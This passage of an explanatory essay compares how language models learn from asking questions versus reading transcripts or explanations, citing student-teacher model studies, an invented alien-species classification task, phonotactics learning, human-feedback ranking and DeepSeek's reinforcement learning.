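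Questions helped more when the lesson was poor. Kendapadi and colleagues gave a student based on Llama 8B, a small open model from Meta, lessons from either GPT-4o or another copy of Llama 8B. Asking five questions raised the student's average score from 71% to 72% after the GPT-4o lessons, and from 65% to 72% after the weaker Llama 8B lessons. The student seems to have used its questions to fill in what the weaker lessons had left out. To show that choosing the questions mattered, the researchers would also need to test a student that got the same amount of extra information without choosing it.

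Another test came close to this by having one model read the questions and answers from a different model's session. Llama 8B scored 61% on average after asking its own questions and 62% after reading the transcripts of Llama 70B, a larger and more capable model. Llama 70B scored 77% with its own questions and 75% with the smaller model's transcripts. Transcripts about unrelated documents did not help, so the models were using what they read.

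In a study by Kendapadi and colleagues, student models that read someone else's conversation did about as well on a quiz as those that asked the questions. This counts against the study's conclusion that reading can't replace active questioning, and it is what we would expect if a record of answered questions can carry everything the answers contained. The models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same throughout the conversation, so their only memory of asking is the text they read before the quiz. If two copies of the same model have the same transcript, it makes no difference which of them asked the questions.

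### Ten invented species and twenty questions

A model that asks about a news article has already learned a lot about news. Patania, Annese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Pedagogy*, removed this advantage by inventing a classification of alien species, with features such as diet and habitat. One copy of GPT-4o had the classification and taught it to another copy in one of ten ways. The learner then played Twenty Questions to identify one species out of eight. Three answers would be enough if each question split the remaining species in half.

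Learners that had heard an organised explanation needed 5.15 questions on average, and those that heard an explanation and could also ask about it needed 5.30. Learners that had only been able to ask needed 12.80, many more than the 7 or so needed by a model with the full classification in front of it. The learners that could only ask knew neither the names of the species nor which features mattered. Ben's questions about Ann's number, by contrast, worked so well because he knew from the start that it was a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000.

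Surprisingly, two groups of learners did better than a model with access to the full classification. The classification was in a format meant for computers, and the explanation may have put the same facts in a more usable order. If so, teaching helped here by organising information, since no teacher could supply more than the complete classification.

*Teaching LLMs Naturally* (Patania, Annese and colleagues, 2026) is a larger follow-up. This time the learners also had to write down the whole classification, which had 50 facts about ten species. The researchers added a control group that read a short glossary without any conversation, and counted how many facts came up in each lesson.

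| How the learner was taught | Facts recovered out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Explanation with pauses for the learner's questions | 50 |
| Organised explanation | 49 |
| The learner's questions alone | 23 |
| Glossary | 19 |
| The teacher's questions alone | 16 |
| Examples first, with the learner left to find the categories | 0 |

The glossary row uses the results labeled "expert with text" in the researchers' chart, which appear to come from this control. The researchers say that teaching beat the glossary in all conditions, but the last two rows contradict this.

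Across the ten methods, the number of facts mentioned in the conversation correlated at 0.89 with the number the learner recovered. This suggests that the successful methods worked mainly by conveying more facts. The best method included questions, but an explanation without them was nearly as good. When the researchers repeated the test with three different classifications, the plain explanation was more reliable, averaging 46 facts against 40 for the method with questions.

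The guessing game gave a less clear result than in 2025. Learners that had only asked questions no longer did significantly worse than the model with the full classification. The number of facts a learner could write down was almost unrelated to how well it played, perhaps because a good player needs only a few facts that divide the species evenly. The poor result for questions alone in the first study may therefore be weak evidence about Twenty Questions in general, though the second study confirms that asking without an explanation is a slow way to learn a whole classification.

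### Asking which words sound right

In the studies with student and teacher models, asking usually provided a different amount of information than reading did. In *Learning Phonotactics from Linguistic Informants*, Breiss, Ross and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem. Their learner studied phonotactics, the rules about which sounds can occur together in a word. English speakers, for example, think "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" couldn't.

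At each of 150 steps, the learner received one word and found out whether it was acceptable. The researchers compared several ways of choosing the word:

- The learner received a random real word of the language, as in a positive presentation.
- It asked about a random string of syllables.
- It looked at up to 100 random strings and asked about the one whose answer would probably tell it most.
- It decided at each step whether a real word or a question of its own was likely to be more useful.

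The informant was a program that contained the rules and always answered correctly. The learner was a small statistical model with a list of 512 sound patterns the language might forbid, and it updated its estimates after every answer.

In one language, four vowels fell into two classes that couldn't mix in neighbouring syllables, while a fifth, "a", could go with either class. Breiss and colleagues measured how often the learner rated an acceptable word above an unacceptable one, averaged over all 150 steps. The typical score was 94.7% with random real words, 94.0% with random questions and 97.3% with the best mixture of real words and chosen questions. The only statistically significant comparison in the study involved the same mixed strategy, on a set of artificial languages that each had 16 forbidden patterns.

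Choosing the question well helped a little, and the theory explains why it couldn't help much. Random questions soon reveal the vowel rule, because two neighbouring vowels clash 32% of the time if all five vowels are equally likely. For the artificial languages, there are about 2⁹⁹ ways to choose 16 patterns out of 512. If each choice gave a different language, even the best questioner would need about 99 yes-or-no answers to identify one for certain, not far below the 150 steps that every learner had.

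The successful learner relied on real words at first, when it knew too little to ask anything useful, and asked more of its own questions later. This fits the result with the alien species, where questions worked best together with an explanation.

Choosing what to try can make a bigger difference for a learner that acts. Agarwal (2026), in *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers*, reports that researchers at OIST, a Japanese research institute, gave a virtual robot a form of curiosity. The robot learned language twice as fast, with some playful detours and toddler-like grammatical mistakes. It didn't ask anyone questions, and the gain probably came from choosing better experiences, because curiosity leads a learner towards experiences it can still learn from.

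### Why "trained on text" is no longer the whole story

Predicting the next word is still the first and largest stage of training a language model, but companies now add stages in which the model produces output and gets feedback on it.

In 2022 OpenAI described how it had used human judges to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. For each of about 33,000 requests, a judge ranked between four and nine of the model's replies. Nine replies have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking can provide at most about 18.5 bits, and all the rankings together at most about 610,000 bits. That is a tiny fraction of the information in the training text, but it showed which of many possible replies the judges preferred, which the text had left open. OpenAI then trained a second model to imitate the judges. This model could rate as many further replies as necessary without taking up the judges' time,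 but its ratings added no new information about their preferences.

In other cases a program can check the answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an example in which a model tried to solve mathematical and programming problems, and training made the approaches that passed the check more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning. One version's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70% without it studying any worked solutions during this training.

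Each check resembles a membership query, since the model proposes an answer and is told whether it belongs to the set of correct ones. If the model succeeds half the time, the result provides one bit of information. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the result provides only about 0.01 bits on average, as in the search for a marked string. Earlier training on text makes the method practical because it gives the model a reasonable chance of finding a correct answer from the start.

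When the model writes a program, it can learn more from tests. A failed test identifies an input for which the program gives the wrong output, like the counterexample in an equivalence query. Passing all the tests doesn't prove the program is right, just as Angluin's random tests don't prove a hypothesis is exactly correct.

A model that runs its own programs during training also sees what the programs do, something Bender and Koller's imagined reader of Java code could never see.

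Even so, a written record can sometimes replace the trial and error. DeepSeek trained a medium-sized model, with 32 billion weights, in two ways. The model solved 47% of the competition problems after reinforcement learning on its own attempts, and 73% when it instead learned from about 800,000 examples, most of them solutions written by DeepSeek's larger model. But the larger model had learned to write such good solutions partly through its own attempts.

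Models can also look things up and try things out during use. A search engine lets a model choose which existing text to read. This helps with rare facts, because the model can find the page that mentions a particular village without going through billions of others, provided it decides to search for it. Search alone can't supply a fact that nobody has written down.

Running an experiment can reveal a cause that existing records leave ambiguous. Suppose a program crashes whenever two settings are both switched on, and its past records never show one on without the other. Those records can't show which setting causes the crash. A model with access to the program can switch off one of them and run it again. It may have learned how to experiment from other people's records, like Lampinen and colleagues' learner, but it still has to test this program to find the cause.

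### Answers that last only as long as the conversation

In reinforcement learning, feedback changes the model's weights, so what the model learns is available to everyone who uses it later. A user's answer during a conversation usually doesn't change the weights. If Dora asks a model to plan a walk to "the bank" and it asks which bank she means, her answer becomes part of the text it reads before replying. The model can then give her the right directions, but it won't have her answer in a conversation with Emil.

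The students in INTERACT and the learners in the alien classification task all worked this way. Their results show what a model can do with answers that are still in its context, but not whether it would retain them afterward. Breiss and colleagues' learner did change its estimates permanently after each answer, but it tracked only 512 patterns. A large language model has billions of weights, and changing them to add one fact can disturb other facts it has learned.

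Developers can work around this limit. A program can save notes from one conversation and show them to the model at the start of the next, so an answer like Dora's is kept as a short written record. A company can also include saved conversations in the training text for a later model, which then learns as Carl does, by reading what another learner asked.
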